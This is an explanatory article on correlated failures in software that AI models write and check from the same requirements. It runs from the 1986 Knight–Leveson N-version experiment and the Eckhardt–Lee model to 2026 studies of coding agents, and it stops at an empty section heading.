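# Shared blind spots in AI models that write and check software from the same requirements

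## What is a shared blind spot, and how can it be measured?

Large language models now write a good deal of software, and the same or other models often test and review it. A shared blind spot is a fault, omission or misreading common to several models, or to a model and whatever checks its work. A second program, a test suite or a review catches an error only if it is correct where the original program is wrong. If both are wrong in the same place, the check passes and the error remains.

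In a hypothetical example, the owner of a shop in Los Angeles asks for a discount coupon that "expires at the end of 31 March", without naming a time zone. One model writes code that compares the coupon's last day with the server's date. A second model writes the tests from the same sentence and interprets it the same way. The code and tests both run on a machine whose clock is set to UTC, the world's reference time, which is seven hours ahead of Los Angeles in late March. Every test passes, but on 31 March the coupon stops working at 17:00 local time, and customers pay full price for the rest of the evening.

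The owner's sentence is part of the specification, the written statement of what a program must do. Each item in a specification is a requirement. Because she left out the time zone, her sentence contains an ambiguity. "The end of 31 March" could mean midnight on the server or midnight in the shop, and the two readings give different results for any purchase between 17:00 and midnight. A purchase at 18:00 on the last day is an edge case, an unusual or boundary input, like an empty list or the largest permitted value. The fault is the defect in the code, here the line that uses the server's date. A failure is a wrong result on a particular input, here one refused coupon. The fault is in the program from the first day but causes no failure until the last evening.

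The test oracle is whatever decides which output is correct. In most tests, it is an expected value that somebody wrote down. The second model tests the boundary, as a careful tester would, by checking that the program refuses the coupon at 00:00 on 1 April, server time. It is then still 17:00 on 31 March in Los Angeles, so the test reaches the input that matters but marks the wrong answer as right. More tests based on the same reading of the requirements would not catch the error.

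People use "shared blind spot" for three situations that are worth keeping apart:

- **The same wrong answer.** Two models each write the coupon code, and both programs refuse the coupon at 18:00. Anyone who compares the outputs sees perfect agreement.
- **The same missing case.** A customer opens the checkout at 23:58 and pays at 00:03. The owner wrote nothing about this, and neither model writes a line for it. The two programs may well behave differently, one charging full price and the other crashing, so a comparison could expose the gap. It will do so only if somebody thinks of trying that input.
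- **A checker that accepts another's error.** A reviewing model reads the code, sees the server's date and approves. It has produced no output to compare with anything. What one can count is how often it approves code that is known to be faulty.

### Counting failures that coincide

A coincident failure occurs when two or more programs fail on the same input. Some coincident failures happen by chance, so researchers compare the observed number with a baseline. The usual baseline is failure independence, which means that one program's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) expresses this condition as a product. If programs A and B fail with probabilities P(A) and P(B), they should fail together with probability P(A) × P(B). Errors that coincide more often than this are correlated errors.

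Suppose each program fails on 5% of inputs. Under independence they fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of inputs, or 0.25%. To express a departure from that figure, researchers often use the correlation φ (phi). They run both programs on the same inputs, write down a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success, and correlate the two lists:

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

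A φ of 1 means that the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 means no more overlap than chance gives, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different ones. With two failure rates of 5% the denominator is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If φ is 0.4, the programs fail together on 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215 of inputs. That is 2.15%, almost nine times the figure under independence. Over 10,000 inputs it looks like this:

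| Outcome | Independent failures | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 9,025 | 9,215 |
| Only A fails | 475 | 285 |
| Only B fails | 475 | 285 |
| Both fail | 25 | 215 |

Each program still fails 500 times, but when A fails, B now also fails 43% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their failures were independent.

For reliable programs, a correlation of 0.4 is much more serious than it sounds. Bishop uses a more direct measure, the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected if the programs failed independently. That ratio is 8.6 in the table. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and φ stays at 0.4, the ratio rises to about 400. The more reliable the programs are, the more a given φ reduces the benefit that a user expected from having two of them.

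Counts are easier to work with in ordinary test suites, which are small. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the number of tests each program fails. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share about F₁ × F₂ / T failures by chance. For example, if two programs fail six and five of 30 tests, the expected overlap is one. If they actually share four, φ is 0.67. Nogueira and colleagues divide the excess of three by the standard deviation expected if the failures were placed at random, which gives a score of 3.6. This score equals φ × √(T − 1), so for a given φ it grows with the number of tests. It measures how hard the overlap is to explain by chance, while φ measures how strong the overlap is. The baseline also assumes that a program is equally likely to fail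 every test, but some inputs are harder than others, so the team scores ordinary tests and edge-case tests separately.

φ has gaps of its own. It does not exist for a program that never fails, because a list of zeros correlates with nothing. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. (N-version programming means building several programs separately from one specification and taking the majority output.) Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, so only 210 of the 1,128 possible pairs had a φ at all. An average over those pairs describes the programs that fail, and it would be a mistake to read it as a description of all 48.

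All these figures also depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson criticized two earlier experiments for assuming independence. When two versions gave the same output, the experimenters took it to be correct without checking it separately, so they would have missed an error that both versions shared. Knight and Leveson instead compared their students' programs with a separate "gold" program. They conceded that the gold program might share a fault with all the others, which their count would then miss, but they thought this very unlikely.

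Using a reference program to judge other programs also means accepting its interpretation of any ambiguous requirement. For example, the specification that Ron and colleagues used does not say whether a program should test an angle directly or through its complement. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the specification's rounding rule they give different results in very close cases. Programs from one Gemini model "failed" in these cases because they used one method and the reference program used the other. Whether that is a fault depends on what the person who wrote the requirement wanted.

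### Why agreement is a poor measure

The rate at which two models agree is a simpler measure, but accurate models agree mostly because both are right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time, as in the table above, agree on 90.5% of items. Moving from independence to a φ of 0.4 raises agreement only to 94.3%, but it raises joint failures from 25 to 215 per 10,000 items.

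One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) did this in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image-recognition networks with people. Their measure, error consistency, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the table, that is (0.943 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.4, which equals φ because the two failure rates are equal.

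*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that two classifiers of very different accuracy can never score high on error consistency, and the same is true of φ. This can hide a shared blind spot in software. Suppose a weak program fails on 10% of inputs and a strong one on 1%, all of them within the weak program's 10%. The weak program then can't catch any of the strong one's failures, yet φ is only 0.30 and error consistency 0.17. For someone who wants to use the weak program as a check, a more useful measure is the share of the strong program's failures that the weak program also has, which here is 100%.

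*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem with error consistency. It records only whether answers are right or wrong, so two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing. Yet whether the wrong answers match decides the vote when only one of three programs is correct. Two identical wrong outputs defeat the correct one, whereas three different outputs leave no majority and at least raise an alarm.

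So many studies look only at cases where both models are wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match, which keeps shared correct answers from inflating the result. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. If two models each picked at random among three wrong options, their answers would match a third of the time. Across pairs of the 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, the average was about 60%.

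Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest to anybody. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores that some questions are harder than others. It also leaves out how often both models err, so it must be reported with a count of joint failures. For code, the usefulness of the match rate depends heavily on the kind of output. A program that returns a price to the cent can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two identical wrong prices are unlikely to be luck. But a program that only accepts or refuses a coupon can be wrong in only one way, so the match rate carries no information because any two such programs that fail together must match.

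### From coincidence to cause

A high φ shows a statistical link but does not explain it. Geirhos and colleagues note that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for the claim that two systems work in the same way. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement of any relation between the two. One may suspect a common origin, but this agreement is not enough to confirm it.

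Unrelated faults can also make programs fail together, through an effect Bishop calls error masking. Suppose the shop ships an order free if it exceeds 50 dollars or carries a valid coupon. Program A wrongly refuses coupons on their last evening, and program B wrongly refuses codes typed in lower case. Neither mistake shows on orders above 50 dollars, because shipping is free anyway. Both can surface only on smaller orders with a valid coupon. If those make up a tenth of all orders, and lower-case typing is unrelated to the time of day, the programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, because the rule hides both faults on the same orders. Bishop found this pattern in programs for a nuclear reactor protection system, where pairs of faults with little or no commonality showed very similar levels of dependence.

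The opposite also happens, when programs share a cause of failure but fail on mostly different inputs. If a third model had taken the coupon's deadline as midnight in Honolulu, its program would accept the coupon until 03:00 the next morning in Los Angeles. It would misread the same phrase as the first program but fail on entirely different purchases. Nogueira and colleagues found something similar when they read the faulty code by hand. In one task, which depended on how values in a grid connect, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most came from the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Comparing only the failed tests would have greatly overstated the variety of mistakes.

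An investigator can use the count to decide where to look, but finding the cause requires either reading the code, as Nogueira and colleagues did, or running an experiment that changes one thing at a time. An easy experiment for the coupon is to add "Los Angeles time" to the requirement, have the same models write the code and the tests again, and see whether the 18:00 failure goes away.

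## Why did programs written by separate people fail on the same inputs?

Engineers guard against worn-out parts by installing several copies of a part and taking a vote among them. Copying a program does little against design faults, because every copy has the same ones. In papers published in 1977 and 1978, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and L. Chen instead proposed N-version programming, in which separate people write each version and a voter compares the outputs while the programs run.

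Running several separately written programs is appealing because they would rarely fail together if their failures were independent. With three programs that each fail on one input in a thousand, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, is that programmers who work independently will rarely make errors that coincide. Some supporters also hoped to save money, because nobody would need to work out the right answer to a test by hand if two programs agreed, and each program could be less reliable than a single one would have to be. Knight and Leveson noted that somebody had even suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a pair for its signals around Gothenburg,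 and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, tested the conjecture with 27 programs that students wrote from one specification for a missile interceptor. Nine were written at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and then decides whether to launch. It produces 241 yes-or-no values, including intermediate results, and a single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure.

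Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The set was different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter that many unusual radar events.

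Individually, the programs did well. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the recent repetition of the experiment with AI-written programs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them.

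Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Using the Irvine program to check the Virginia program would have caught none of its failures, even though the two programmers studied at opposite ends of the country.

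### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Faults in only one program were often slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The researchers suggested that testing may catch slips more easily and leave behind mistakes that come from misunderstanding the problem.

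*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same programs, traced the failures back to the code. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, errors that looked different caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues attribute this to special inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. For example, three points in a line could cause errors in one programmer's calculation of a circle and another's calculation of an angle. Separating the two programmers more strictly wouldn't help, and Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to how people develop the programs would probably not reduce such faults much.

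Maps of the inputs that triggered some of these faults fit that explanation. In work reported in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), Paul Ammann and Knight varied two radar coordinates at a time and held everything else fixed. The failures formed patches with no correct answers inside them. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight could map one in steps of 0.2 but needed steps of 0.000001 for another. A few hundred random tests can easily miss a patch that small.

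### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They pointed to the lack of a prescribed development method, the small problem and the 200-case entry test. In their view, a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (January 1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. They also explained that the students did their own testing in addition to the 200 cases. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional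 experience.

The critics also cited a newer UCLA experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the long specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. More importantly, the UCLA team counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The 1990 fault analysis shows that different faults can also cause such shared failures.

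Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed and the voter could have raised an alarm. How much this matters depends on the application, since a railway can stop its trains when the programs disagree, but an aircraft needs a backup that can keep it flying.

The reply has held up well on whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included Kelly repeated the test with twenty versions of an aerospace program, written by sixty programmers from four universities. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) described this experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also found that failures were not independent.

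The critics had a stronger argument about the value of a strict process. According to Bishop, no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions in a later experiment that used the UCLA process. In the 1986 experiment, one fault appeared in four of the 27 versions. Bishop suspects that the interceptor was close to a worst case for error masking, because its specification combines many conditions with OR. He estimates that masking alone could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. But the NASA program had little scope for masking, and its versions still shared many faults.

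No experiment could have confirmed that separately written programs fail independently in the systems that most needed them to. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two of them should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

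### Why uneven difficulty is enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses a mathematical model to explain why programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. The model covers all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) (theta) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. This proportion is close to 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

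Now pick two programs at random. Their authors worked separately, so on a particular input x both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs in use. With E for that average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives:

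P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, since E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program. The second term is the excess over that rate. It is a variance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs picked in this way fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their authors never met or used the same textbook.

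Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that half of all programs fail on each difficult input while none fail on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of inputs. But if one program fails, the input must be difficult, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, of inputs, a hundred times as many.

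The model also covers voting. On an input with difficulty θ, at least two of three programs fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In each row of this table, a single program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, and only the spread of the failures changes:

| Difficulty of the inputs | Two programs both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.005 on every input | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| θ = 0.1 on 5% of inputs | 0.05% | 0.14% |
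| θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| θ = 1 on 0.5% of inputs | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the third row, a vote among three programs is no better than a single program. If θ is above one half, voting makes failure more likely. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and larger panels are wrong even more often. Voting therefore protects only against errors that a minority of programmers make.

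These are averages over all the programs that people might write, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. In the example above, the same half of the programs might fail on every input in the difficult 1%. The average would still be 0.25%, but a quarter of all pairs would fail together on 1% of inputs and the rest would never fail together.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989), the programs can come from two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate then becomes:

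P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose half of the programs from each method fail on 1% of inputs, but the two sets of difficult inputs do not overlap. Then a program from A and a program from B never fail together, whereas both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs if their failures were independent. Deliberate diversity can therefore do better than independence, at least in principle.

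But a small overlap in difficult inputs removes this advantage. In the same example, the two programs fail together more often than independent programs would once their methods share more than 1% of their difficult inputs. If the methods share 10%, the joint failure rate rises to 0.025%, ten times the independent rate. That is still a tenth of the rate for two programs produced by the same method, so using different methods can help even when failures are far from independent.

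Negative correlation does occur in real programs. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor protection programs where one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so the two were never wrong on the same input. Finding methods that reliably produce such pairs is harder. Bishop reports, for example, that the choice of programming language had little bearing on how often common faults occurred.

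### Faults in the specification

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an unclear specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier group ran into ambiguities. According to Bishop, the specification was the main cause of common faults in many other experiments. In one of these, three versions of a program to shut down a nuclear reactor had 104 faults at first, and only 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults, so ten of the 18 faults that remained came from the specification.

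Ambiguity can also make programs differ. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, all the faults they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults each occurred in only one version, because the other teams had read the text differently, and two each occurred in two versions. Comparing programs exposes an ambiguity only if at least one programmer reads it differently from the others. In the coupon example, θ for a purchase at 18:00 is the proportion of programmers who take "the end of 31 March" to mean midnight on the server. If they all do, θ is 1, and comparing versions will not reveal the problem, however many there are.

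In the UCLA process, when one team found an ambiguity or other problem in the specification, the coordinator sent every team a correction and checked that they had acted on it. In the six-language experiment, only two common faults came from the specification, one because of illegible text and the other because a team had not acted on a change. The next experiment to use the process found no such faults after acceptance testing. The process removes unclear requirements, but a clear requirement can still be wrong. Bishop warns that extra versions may then achieve only "high conformity to the wrong specification", and he suggests that a second system that works differently may be a better investment.

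### Are several versions still worth having?

The counts in the 1986 paper show that voting among several versions can prevent many failures even when the versions do not fail independently. The 27 programs each failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs. A vote among three programs picked at random would have failed on about 37, compared with about one if failures had been independent. Voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19, compared with more than 600 under independence. Since no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input, a vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

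The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that, even when failures are correlated, a buyer should consider whether the same effort could make one version equally reliable. He doubted that the known ways of improving a single program could match the gain from using several. For the interceptor, that gain was a factor of 19, which would be hard to match with better testing. But one program accounted for half of all the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it, and more testing might also have caught its faults.

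Other experiments showed smaller gains. Knight and Leveson report that voting among three programs in Kelly's experiment reduced the failure rate only from 27% to 20%. For the NASA programs, Bishop reports an average improvement of only a factor of four, but results varied widely. Depending on the operating mode, between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. A buyer cannot easily tell in advance how well a particular group will perform.

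Bishop treats the choice between one version and three as a gamble. Let p be the chance that a version contains no faults. The chance that at least two of three versions are fault-free is then p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so the extra versions bring no benefit. At p = 0.9 the risk of not having a fault-free majority is 2.8%, compared with a 10% risk that a single version is faulty. At p = 0.99 the risk falls from 1% to 0.03%. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that two faulty versions always outvote the correct one, even when their faults differ. Still, it goes against the early hope that voting could make up for poorly tested programs, because extra versions reduce the risk by the largest factor when each one is already likely to be correct.

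The risk is lower if the system can stop safely when two programs disagree. The pair is then dangerous only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − p)², where p is the probability that each program is correct. At p = 0.5 that is 25%, half the risk of relying on a single program or on a vote among three. But the system will not stop if both programs give the same wrong answer.

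## Do programs written by different AI models fail together?

Programs written by different AI models fail together much more often than chance would explain. Two groups that published large tests in June and July 2026 agree on this, but they disagree on whether it is worthwhile to run several AI-written programs and take a vote on their outputs, which is called N-version programming. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 interceptor experiment with AI models in place of students, and recommend the method. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on programming-contest problems and found that voting brought only a modest gain. The two teams compared voting with different baselines, and a single very bad program accounts for much of the gain that Ron and colleagues report.

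### The interceptor specification, forty years later

Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. A harness is the software that gives a model files, tools and instructions, and the two together form a coding agent. Each agent wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 example inputs with their correct outputs, and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers. The prompt suggested no algorithm.

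As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and only four gave a wrong answer. The team then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which they had checked with 82 separate tests.

The 48 programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and 27 of them never failed. The students' programs in the 1986 experiment failed on 702 on average. Shape of Code warns against concluding that AI models are more reliable than people, because later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment. Two or more of the AI-written programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

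That is an excess of 3.7 times, compared with about ten times in 1986, but the AI-written programs were not more independent than the students'. The ratio is lower largely because of one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 combined. A program that fails so often will overlap with others by chance. Without it, the number of joint failures expected under independence would fall from 115 to about 30, while the observed number would hardly change. The count also treats an input on which 18 programs fail the same as one on which two fail.

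The correlation φ shows how close the overlaps were in the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once:

| Pairs of programs | Pairs with a defined φ | Failed on exactly the same inputs | φ zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harness | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different harnesses | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |

Changing the harness made some difference, but more than half of these pairs still failed on identical inputs. The study cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because each harness ran its own set of models (Codex, for example, ran only OpenAI's). The 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test never failed, so they are not in the table.

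### One geometry mistake in 18 programs

The counts Ron and colleagues published fit a simple pattern. Eighteen of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those programs fail on nothing else. Two other programs fail together on ten more inputs, which brings the number of inputs with shared failures to 429. On every other input, at most one program fails.

Most of the failing programs went wrong on two conditions that test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The test requires the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no obtuse angle. If the triangle has one, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

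The smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle, which passes through all three, has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit. A Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this mistake. It first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle, which is enough for an obtuse triangle, but it then calculates the circumcircle and rejects the points anyway. Points that lie nearly in a line also caused trouble for the students in 1986.

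Programs with this mistake appear in all three languages and come from several harnesses. The agents used the wrong geometry to decide whether three points fit inside a circle, a question with only one correct answer. So weaknesses in the specification, to which Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors, don't explain this one well.

The angle condition described in the first section is different because the specification allows two methods for it. The methods can disagree because the specification's comparison rule treats two numbers as equal if they differ by only a tiny proportion of their size, so larger numbers get a wider margin.

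Suppose the margin is one millionth of the numbers being compared, the limit is an angle of 1 radian, and the actual angle is three millionths of a radian smaller. A program that measures the angle directly finds a difference larger than the margin, so it treats the angle as smaller than the limit. The Gemini 3.1 Pro programs instead measure the rest of the full turn, so they compare two numbers close to 5.28. The margin is then more than five millionths, and they treat the same two angles as equal. The ambiguity affected far fewer programs than the circle did.

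Other mistakes appeared in only a few programs. One program measured the distance to a line segment where the specification requires the distance to an infinite line, and others did not check whether a condition applied.

### What a vote among three removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Sixty-eight percent of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. The researchers call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

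The pattern described above shows which failures the vote removed. A trio fails on the 419 shared inputs if at least two of its members come from the group of 18. That is true of 5,406 trios, or 31%, and these account for nearly all the failures that remain:

| Where the failures occur | Average per program | Average per trio |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | less than 0.1 |
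| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost every failure that programs did not share, but only a sixth of those on the shared inputs. Most of the unshared failures came from the one very bad program. Without that program, voting cut the average number of failures from 173 per program to 123 per trio, a reduction of 29%. With it included, the reduction was 66%.

Larger panels would improve on this only slowly. Of all possible five-program panels, 27% would still have a majority from the group of 18. A vote among all 48 would be right every time, because 18 is less than half.

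The students' programs benefited much more from voting. Individually, they failed almost twice as often as the AI-written ones, but three of them voting together failed on only about 37 inputs. At most eight of the 27 students' programs failed on the same input, compared with 18 of the 48 AI-written programs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs.

The exact numbers also depend on how the experimenters generate those inputs. In a follow-up post, Shape of Code points out that a different distribution of radar points changes the average distance between them, and several of the conditions, including those about circles, depend on distance. Each agent also wrote only one program per language, so the experiment cannot show how much a model's programs would differ between attempts.

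### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

A single specification might happen to contain a trap that many models fall into. Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 problems from programming contests. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and the strongest were OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 mini.

The models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts. One prompt asked only for a program, another told the model to reason step by step first, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at each combination of language and prompt, producing 900 programs per problem in total across the models.

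The team chose problems of medium difficulty, dropping 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy. Their results therefore describe tasks that give these models trouble and can't show how often models fail together on everyday work. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge-case tests. The team discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a buyer would. Another 40% passed every test. The comparison of failures covers the remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

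For each pair of these programs, the team calculated the score described in the first section, here called Z. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and share S failures, then:

Z = (S − F₁F₂/T) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))]

A Z of 0 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. On ordinary tests, the average Z was 2.04, and 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if they failed independently.

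The choice of model mattered most. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower on average than pairs from the same model, while changing the prompting strategy lowered the score by 0.03. Some combinations of models failed together much less often than others, with an average Z of 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models. Strong models tended to fail in different places from the others, but programs from the same strong model still failed alike.

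To measure what this means for voting, Nogueira and colleagues used redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that a vote actually achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (actual reliability of the vote − reliability of one program) / (reliability under independence − reliability of one program)

Suppose three programs each pass 90% of tests. If they failed independently, a majority vote would pass 97.2%, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the vote actually passes 93.1%, the gain is 3.1 points and the effectiveness is 3.1/7.2, or 0.43.

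That is also the average the team found for three programs, and adding two more raised it only to 0.44. The averages depend on what the programs in a panel had in common:

| What the panel shares or mixes | Three programs, shared | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, shared | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
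| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better in trios with other models than in trios of their own programs. The best combination was again GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. But five programs from Ministral 3 and a small Qwen model were less reliable together than a single program.

Asking a model for an unconventional solution changed very little, even in the code itself. On CodeBLEU, a measure of how similar two pieces of code are in wording and structure, pairs of C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76, while pairs from different models averaged 0.55. Using the same prompting strategy for both programs raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. But programs that look different can still fail in the same places, so a low CodeBLEU score is not evidence that one program is an independent check on the other.

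### What the faulty programs had in common

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. They mainly chose problems where the programs' failures were either very similar or very different.

When programs failed in similar ways, the cause was usually easy to see. In one task, many programs worked through a long calculation step by step instead of using a direct formula, and all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest ones. In another task, programs reserved too much memory and crashed in the same way.

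Different failures often shared a cause too, as in the grid task described in the first section. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, wrote half of the 34 faulty programs for that task.

These results help explain why the choice of model matters more than the prompt. A stronger model can avoid a slow algorithm, but a second weak model will often use the same slow algorithm as the first. For this kind of fault, replacing a weak program may help more than adding another weak one to outvote it.

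### Are shared failures worse on edge cases?

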